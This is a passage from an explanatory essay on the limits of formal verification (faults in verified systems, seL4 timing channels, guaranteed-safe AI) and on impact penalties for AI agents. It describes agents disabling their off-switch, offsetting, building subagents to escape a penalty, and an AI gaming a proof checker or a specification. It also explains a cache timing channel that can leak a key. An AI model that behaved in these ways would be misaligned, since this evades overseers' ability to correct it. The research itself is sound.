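For the input 3, 1, 3, the first condition allows many outputs, including the empty list and the list 1, 3. The two conditions together allow only the list 1, 3, 3.

The repaired specification still sets no limit on time or memory. If the programmer's model of the surroundings includes unlimited memory, she can prove her routine correct and still have it crash on a list of ten million items. In the conditional form "if A, then G", A is the model of the surroundings and G is the specification. The proof shows that G follows from A, but someone has to check by other means that A is true and that G is what people wanted.

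### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in distributed systems whose software came with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate, often so that a service keeps running when one of them breaks. Such systems are very hard to program correctly because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and a machine can crash halfway through a task.

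The study covered three research prototypes. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several servers, so that users see what looks like one reliable machine. The servers stay in agreement by following published protocols, MultiPaxos and Raft respectively. Chapar stores data under names and gives a weaker guarantee, that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

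Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months. They read the code, specifications and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and guessed which might be false. They also ran the systems while a tool called a fuzzer duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors, all of which a real operating system may do. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they checked for faults already known from unverified systems.

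They found 16 faults.

| Where the fault lay | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success. |
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one. |
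| Protocols | 0 | |

Of the 11 shim-layer faults, five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang.

One of the communication faults was in Chapar, whose servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues built a test in which one user stores "NA" under a name and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads the request and stores "Reply" under another name. The network then delivers the first update a second time, and the server applies it, overwriting "Request" with "NA". A third user now sees the reply but not the request, which Chapar's guarantee is supposed to prevent. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model requires. This was correct, but they had connected the program to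 a network that did not behave that way.

One fault in Verdi arose in a function that its tools had generated from verified code. When a server falls behind, the leading server runs this function to list the entries the other has missed. The function's logic was correct, but it calls itself once for every entry, and each call uses a little memory. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of memory and crashed. The server trying to recover could then crash the others one after another. The model had no limit on memory, so this was an unmodelled channel, and the sorting routine above could fail in the same way.

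Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to disable the part that discards repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, although it could now add two if a user re-sent the request "add one". IronFleet's developers said that they had known about this, that they did not understand the guarantee to cover repeated requests, and that the application could discard the repeats itself. That division of labour is defensible, but anyone who built on IronFleet would have had to know about it, and Fonseca and colleagues say it was not obvious to them at first.

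Together, the two worst faults in the tools would have caused any program to be approved, even one that asserted something false. The IronFleet package contained mismatched libraries that made the proving program crash. The build tool missed the crash because it read the first line of the output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line that reported the crash.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in every system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a programmer's mistake in verified code goes undetected only if the specification or the verifier contains a second mistake that hides it.

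Those 12 protocol bugs made up about 2% of a sample of 555 bugs. Another 390 were in data storage and management tools, most of which the three prototypes either lacked or had not verified. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Even so, the proofs seem to have eliminated protocol bugs, which are the most difficult kind of mistake but not the most common.

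The study also excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so it can't show that those parts are sound. The faults it found were concentrated in the connecting parts, which typically came to a few hundred lines of code. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for just those parts detect 13 of the 16 faults. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no shim-layer faults, so extending the proof to cover more of the system seems to help.

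### seL4 and the time a processor takes

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core part of the system that controls what each program may read or change. Its proofs rule out whole classes of common programming error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They apply to the kernel's C code and, on some processors, to the binary code that the machine runs. The seL4 project publishes a list of the assumptions behind these proofs.

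seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level assembly code for one family of processors and about 1,200 lines of code that starts the kernel. It also lists the assumption that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proofs assume that no such device overwrites the kernel, so anyone who installs one has to verify its driver. The seL4 team argues that these assumptions are not limitations, because an exhaustive list reduces the job of checking from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific items. This seems right, and Chapar's users would have benefited from a similar list with "the network never duplicates a message" on it.

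seL4's confidentiality proof shows that a program can't pass secrets to another program that isn't allowed to have them, assuming that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The seL4 team writes of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

The main exception is timing, and Sison explains how it works in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small and much faster than main memory. Two programs with separate data may still share a cache, and a malicious program can use it to send a secret to a second program. To send a 1, it reads a lot of its own data, which pushes the second program's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing. The second program then reads its own data and times the read, and a slow read means 1. At a hypothetical rate of 1,000 rounds a second, they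 could transfer a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. Neither program touches the other's memory, so the kernel's access rules hold throughout.

The original model left this out because it described the hardware at the level programmers normally rely on, which specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. Caches don't appear at that level because they change the speed of a computation without changing its result. In a model without time, nobody can learn anything from a clock, and the theorem that no secrets leak is true of the model. The team acknowledged this limit in 2013, in slides from NICTA, an Australian research centre, which state that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels".

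To bring timing inside the boundary, the kernel has to control every part of the processor that retains traces of past activity. It can either give each program a separate share of that part, or wipe the part when it switches programs and then wait until a fixed moment, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. Researchers found that the common processors they tested had no instruction for wiping some of these parts, so some channels could not be closed. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an open-source processor design with the missing features, and is still extending the proofs to cover them. On an ordinary processor, users have to deal with timing "empirically", as the seL4 project puts it.

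Sison describes another gap, between the kernel and the programs that run on it. The proofs show that the kernel's code matches an abstract specification, but nobody had proved that this specification matches the reference manual that programmers read. One unproved case was a call in which a program waits for a signal from another program. Sison's group has nearly finished the proofs for a few such cases.

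### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems guarantees of this kind, which they argue testing can't provide. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. An autonomous car might drive a million miles without help, but that figure would stop being valid if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

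The scheme has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts the consequences of the AI's outputs. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. Without a world model, one could prove things about the AI's outputs but not about their consequences, such as whether somebody gets hurt. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

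The seL4 team had to model a processor, but for many uses of AI, a world model would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide. A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to simplify the laws of physics correctly rank higher still. An engineer could combine these, using a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the people.

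Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the physical world cannot be modelled well enough for formal proofs of AI safety. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with perfect rules a prover would need detailed data on the starting conditions. Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that the onboard software would run correctly but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson thinks researchers should not expect machines that provably never make dangerous DNA, or chatbots that provably never misinform.

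Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), speaking only for herself. She argues, among other things, that a model can be conservative. For example, it can be enough to show correctly that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. She argues that infection by a new virus could similarly be ruled out by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair could let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biosecurity is too hard for current capabilities.

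The virus example is clever because it replaces an impossible calculation with one that may only be very difficult. But it does this by narrowing G to "this virus cannot infect a human", so a virus that destroyed crops would pass and its harm would not be counted.

Conservative models also restrict what a provably safe system can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi's world model allows any pedestrian to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop, during which a pedestrian could cover six metres. To guarantee that nobody can get in front of it while it is moving, the car must not drive at that speed if anyone is within six metres of its path ahead, which rules out most streets with a pavement. At 2 metres per second, the car stops in 0.4 seconds and the margin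 shrinks to 1.2 metres, so the engineers could prove the safety of a taxi that goes at little more than walking pace. To go faster, they would have to assume that people on the pavement mostly stay there, which could be false.

Conservative models can be both correct and informative enough to be useful, since engineers already use them for aircraft controllers, but nobody has yet produced such a model for a city full of people. A commenter on Ammann's post calls the idea of such models "risible", which is too strong as a general claim.

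The second reply is that the guarantee can include uncertainty. Dickson wrote that supporters of the approach expect failure rates of effectively zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the 2024 paper asks only for a bound on the risk, and on this point Dickson's description of the paper is unfair. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI stays safe for *n* steps according to the model, then

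$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

ε measures how often the world departs from the model. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. A 99.9% guarantee requires an ε of about one in a million. The proof can't establish how closely the world matches the model, so someone has to estimate ε from outside the proof. Ord and colleagues met the same difficulty with very small risk estimates.

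Ammann's third reply is to check the assumptions while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted. If they diverge, control passes to a simpler backup, and the verifier only has to show that the system never enters a state from which the backup couldn't recover it. The same commenter calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection overlooks that the guarantee is conditional on the assumptions, A, which the monitor checks.

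A more serious problem is that the fallback has to be safe too. In the San Francisco blackout, stopping to wait for advice was a cautious fallback for each Waymo car, but it held up an ambulance.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety, since they all depend on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. seL4 supports this, because its published list included timing. Chapar supports it less well, because its developers wrote their assumption about the network into the model and still connected the program to a network that violated it.

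They also suggest that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an AI could be dangerous long before anyone had a world model good enough to guarantee its safety, because a safety proof has to cover every route, while a plan needs only one that works.

The two sides disagree less about where the approach applies. Ammann thinks it suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not find it promising for chatbots. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and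 says they "remain challenging to construct".

### What AI has changed

AI is making proofs easier to find. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on a standard set of formalised mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. Progress since then has been fast enough to disrupt the plans of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed. The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI to find proofs.

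According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled that part in November 2025 because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes an investor-backed London startup whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

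Reducing the work needed to prove software correct would matter a great deal for security. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites an earlier American military project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was that this work grew too quickly with the size of the software. AI tools might remove that obstacle, though the thesis presents this as an aim, not yet a result.

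There is much less evidence that AI has improved world models. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find cases where it goes wrong, but she wants human experts to write and audit it, because an AI's mistakes or hidden aims could otherwise enter it. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in the medicines industry to model the supply of medicines, and a better theorem prover would not have replaced those interviews.

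The programme has moved towards software. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and opened one for cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and does not say that world models proved too hard. It still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but for now the programme is concentrating on systems whose surroundings are mostly other computers.

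Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the assumptions become the main things people have to trust. Dalrymple has suggested that a proof checker is also useful for training AI, because proving a program correct in all cases is much harder to fake than passing a set of tests. That is true if the specification is complete and the checker works. An AI rewarded for satisfying the programmer's first specification for sorting could learn to return the empty list, and one trained against IronFleet's faulty build tool could have learned to crash the prover.

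Fonseca and colleagues recommend a precaution that would catch both problems: break the program on purpose and see whether it still passes.

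## Impact penalties and what they count as a side effect

In AI safety, a side effect is a change that the task doesn't need and that the designer's instructions don't mention. A robot told to carry a box across a room, for example, might break a vase in its path, scratch the floor or step on the cat. The list of changes to forbid has no obvious end, so a designer can use an impact penalty instead. The penalty subtracts points whenever the machine changes the world more than its task requires, without specifying which changes are bad. It will miss any harm that the designer's measure of change doesn't register.

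### Low impact without a list of values

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were worried about very powerful AI with simple goals. An AI with the goal of filtering spam from an email account could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They proposed to give such an AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with enormous success.

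"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes measuring an AI's impact against the world in which nobody ever successfully turned it on. To make this precise, the proposal has the "on" signal pass through a hypothetical unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, and defines X as the event that the signal gets through.

The difficulty is that everything has some impact. If the AI moves a few atoms, the weather will eventually be different. Armstrong and Levinstein really want the AI to have "no important impact", and one of their proposals for capturing this has the nickname "twenty billion questions". The designer describes the world with a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each possible set of answers V, the AI estimates the probability with and without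 itself, and R is the largest difference:

$$R = \max_V |P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \text{not } X)|$$

No single fact on the list has to matter, because the hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them. Using probabilities also largely avoids penalizing the AI for chance effects. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter and this happens to tip a very close election, the consequences are large, but nobody could have predicted them, so the probabilities barely change.

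Setting μ, the weight on the impact penalty, is hard. The designer could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might take the AI straight from doing nothing to being dangerous.

### Relative reachability and the vase

Later researchers looked for penalties that a computer could calculate. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures change by what the agent has made harder or impossible to bring about.

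A state is a description of the whole environment at one moment. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y. The discount γ is at most 1 and makes slow routes count for less. If γ is exactly 1, reachability is just the best available chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares the current state s<sub>t</sub> with a baseline state s′<sub>t</sub>, which stands for how things would otherwise have been:

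$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

For each state s in the set of all states S, the formula takes how much less reachable s has become, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times d, where β plays the same role as μ.

Suppose that there are only two states, vase intact and vase broken, that the baseline is an intact vase, and that γ is 1.

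| State to reach | Reachability if the vase is intact | Reachability if the vase is broken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is (1 + 0)/2, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 1/2. If β is 1 and the shortcut through the vase saves the agent time worth 0.1 points, the agent will walk around the vase.

Now suppose the designer's description of the room records where the robot is but leaves out the vase, which puts the vase outside the system boundary. "Intact" and "broken" are then the same state. Everything that was reachable before the crash is still reachable afterwards, so the penalty is 0, and raising β makes no difference.

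Averaging over all states corrects a fault in a simpler penalty, which measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline. That penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette and, once it has broken one, incurs no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

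Relative reachability does better, but the penalty it adds for each further side effect shrinks quickly. With two vases there are four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two of the four unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking the other adds only 1/4. With ten vases, breaking the last one adds about a thousandth, so an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to spare the tenth.

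### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how well the agent could still pursue various goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which nobody actually wants the agent to pursue. For each goal i, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

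$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$$

and the agent's new reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The division stops the penalty from depending on the units in which the designer happened to measure the goals.

Suppose the two auxiliary goals are putting flowers in the vase and watering a plant by the window, and the agent can collect 10 points on either. Breaking the vase reduces the points available on the first goal to 0 and doesn't affect the second. The penalty of 10 is divided by 20 and multiplied by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, so the final penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.33.

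Relative reachability is roughly AUP with one auxiliary goal for every state, which is to reach that state. But AUP also penalises gains in ability. This matters when an agent's designers are about to switch it off for correction. If the agent disables the switch, it becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't cover that gain. However, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains can get in the way of changes people want.

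### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each board had one tempting side effect. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 from a score the agent couldn't see if the agent caused the side effect. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

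| Board | Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushes a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumps into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disables its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescues a vase, then puts it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stops a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

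The comparison slightly overstates AUP's advantage. Turner and colleagues themselves expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and penalised gains. The version of AUP that passed everything also had a perfect model of the board, and a version without one failed Correction. More surprisingly, AUP needed very few auxiliary goals. Five random ones were enough on the Options board.

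In the 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues ran their own comparison of penalties and baselines, and both relative reachability and AUP did well with the right baseline. But they chose the penalty weight β for each board by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A designer who had such a score could give it to the agent directly. Their 2020 study avoided this problem by using the heaviest weight at which the agent could still do its task.

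Relative reachability requires comparing every state with every other, which is infeasible on anything much bigger than these boards. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It should leave the green cells alone, but the reward doesn't account for them.

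*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal and, on most tasks, another 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

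| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered, so this is evidence that a penalty can protect things its designer didn't list, but the evidence is uneven. Agents trained with a crude penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and third tasks, though they earned less reward, and on the fourth they usually earned none. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the levels they had trained on, although AUP still reduced side effects when every level was new. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse,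 which the researchers hadn't expected. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### The baseline

Both penalties compare what the agent did with a baseline of what might have happened instead. Researchers have mostly used three baselines, and each gives the agent a different bad incentive.

| Baseline | The agent's effects are compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent takes a diner's sushi away so that he can't eat it. |
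| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase, collects the reward and puts it back in danger. |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase. |

A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry person. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent that uses the starting state as its baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline removes this reason, because he would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

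In a variant of the sushi example, the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. Because the vase would have smashed if the agent had done nothing, a penalty that counts gains as well as losses adds 1/2 in the two-state example for every step on which the vase is still whole. With 15 steps left, that comes to 7.5 points (times β). The agent can stop the penalty from growing by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which researchers call offsetting.

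Stepwise inaction removes the agent's incentive to undo its work, because it penalizes the agent only once, when the agent picks up the vase. But this baseline misses the delayed effects of earlier actions. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken whether or not the agent did anything on that step, so the agent receives no penalty. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, assuming the agent does nothing more. This requires a model of the environment good enough to predict the fall.

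Rollouts still give the agent the wrong incentive when it can prevent a delayed harm. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shops. The rollout predicts that the wind will blow in and break a vase, so the agent receives the penalty for the vase immediately. Closing the door behind it would not reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do so, even though this is a kind of offsetting that people want.

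In the 2020 study, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the ordinary inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent earns reward as long as the rescued vase is whole, it won't put the vase back on the belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They consider the problem unsolved, since many tasks also have no clear finished state and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might make the agent ignore other damage.

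Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. This is fine for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a motorway crashes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee on the seats changes nothing compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but the designer has to know the agent's task to define it. Even standing still can do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped in the San Francisco blackout.

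### How far ahead to look

The time horizon can change a penalty by a factor of hundreds. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays switched on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. On the Correction board, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, so it can do nothing on the first and still disable the switch on the second. A penalty calculated one step ahead is therefore based on a gain of only 1 point from disabling the switch immediately, although the real alternative is being shut down and losing all 250.

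This is why the version of AUP without a model of the board failed that test. The version that passed simulated events up to the ninth step and compared the results there, so it would miss any later effects. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps, giving less weight to distant ones. In principle this catches effects after any delay, but their efficient way of calculating the sum works only in deterministic environments.

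Looking further ahead also creates a problem, because the simulation assumes that the agent takes its next action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in such a simulation, so it is penalized for a fall that was never going to happen. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, which would be more accurate but would make the penalty depend on the agent's own plans.

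### An agent that builds another agent

All these formulas assume it is clear what counts as "the agent". In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent could escape the penalty by building a second agent.

In his example, a robot on a grid earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to get a red button pressed, and the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could do that. The parts of another robot lie next to the first. With stepwise inaction, an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty, since doing nothing is the baseline. So the robot assembles the parts, which doesn't affect how quickly it could reach the red button. It programs the new robot to wait for two turns and then do whatever earns the reward. Then it switches the new robot on and does nothing from then on. The penalty is zero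 throughout, and nothing restrains the new robot. According to an earlier post, *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, the same trick defeats every impact measure that uses this baseline, including twenty billion questions.

Rollouts help only sometimes. If the simulation assumes that the builder follows a particular policy, the builder can instruct the new robot to protect the builder's abilities while the builder follows that policy, and otherwise to do as it pleases. The builder then does something else. This workaround fails if the simulated policy is to do nothing, because the builder is really doing nothing too, so the new robot can't tell the simulation from reality.

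The ordinary inaction baseline works better. It always compares the world with one in which the builder never acted, so the new robot can't simply press the red button, though it can stand right next to it. The penalty was supposed to stop the builder from gaining the power to do certain things, but now it only stops the new robot from doing them. Penalties for losing abilities still mostly work, because the builder has to keep its own abilities.

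A designer could try to fix this by counting the new robot's abilities as the builder's, but would then have to define which objects are agents. Armstrong's robot could get the same result by rolling a boulder at the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved by deciding to turn south. The robot might not need a helper at all. If it disabled its own ability to turn while walking, it could walk right past the red button without ever gaining the power to press it.

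These constructions use small grids, and with many auxiliary goals the new robot would have to satisfy many constraints at once. But Armstrong found several by hand, and anyone who relies on the penalty for safety is assuming that a capable agent won't find one.

Drawing the boundary around a single agent can also hide the combined effect of many agents. If a thousand robots each take one bucket of water from a pond, each has a low impact, but together they empty the pond. Armstrong and Levinstein raised this possibility in 2017 and suggested making each AI indifferent to what the others do. They described this as a patch for one particular issue.

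### Whether options can stand in for values

Impact penalties are supposed to spare designers from spelling out what people value. But deciding which effects are important is already a value judgement, and Lindner and colleagues argue that every impact measure depends on one. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases ten kilograms of oxygen and an equally productive one releases one kilogram of poison, the AI will choose the one that releases poison. A heavier penalty shuts down the plant, and a lighter one weakens the AI's incentive to limit waste of any kind, so no penalty weight λ leads to the right choice. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

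Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli have a good reply, which is that different goals tend to require the same things. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what that is. For example, broken factory equipment is bad for almost any plan that involves the factory. If goals didn't overlap like this, we would expect to need an enormous number of random ones to protect the crate, but five were enough. The SafeLife results also suggest that goals overlap.

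I̶n̶ relative reachability, however, any independent change that can't be undone puts half the states out of reach.

If the description records people only as alive or dead, a person's death receives a penalty of 1/2, the same as a scratch on the floor. A richer description would increase the penalty for the death, because the death would rule out every state in which that person is alive and doing something. But the decision to describe people in more detail than floors reflects the designer's values.

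Preserving the agent's options also protects people less well when they and the agent need different things. An AI that poisons a river can still run its plant at any speed, so its options are intact unless someone included the river in its description of the world. Without an account of human values, preserving options is therefore useful mainly for protecting things the agent itself could use or restore. It is not a general way to distinguish important effects from trivial ones.

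Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but wrote, in remarks reproduced in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on what he saw as the core problems of AI alignment. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the field more sympathetically but still found a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

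### Counting effects on others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, observe that the earlier measures consider only the agent's own future abilities. They add the prospects of everyone else. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, its reward for that step is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where r<sub>1</sub> is its ordinary reward, each V is a guess at how good the final state is for others, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. They call α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> "caring coefficients".

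Their test environment has a factory with only one key. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent loses 2 points by returning the key and the workers who come next gain 8. With α<sub>1</sub> and γ at 1, the agent returns the key if α<sub>2</sub> is more than 1/4. AUP might not penalise keeping it, since an agent holding the key can still do everything it could do before.

Adding up the effects on everyone allows the agent to harm one person if it helps another enough, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also try a version that counts only the person who ends up worst off. Another version penalises harm without rewarding help, although they admit that the agent might still do damage and then just enough good to balance it. All of these versions need an estimate of what other people want, which impact penalties were meant to avoid needing. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids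 this by having the agent project its own kinds of reward onto others, which works to the extent that those others resemble the agent.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) first rules out actions that would unacceptably harm the recipient of care, then lets the agent pursue its own objective among the remaining actions, rather than weighing harm against the task. This prevents a large reward from offsetting a large harm, but somebody still has to define what harm is acceptable.

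### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work applies these ideas to agents built on language models, which write code, send messages and change databases. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. They also adjust λ during use:

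$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

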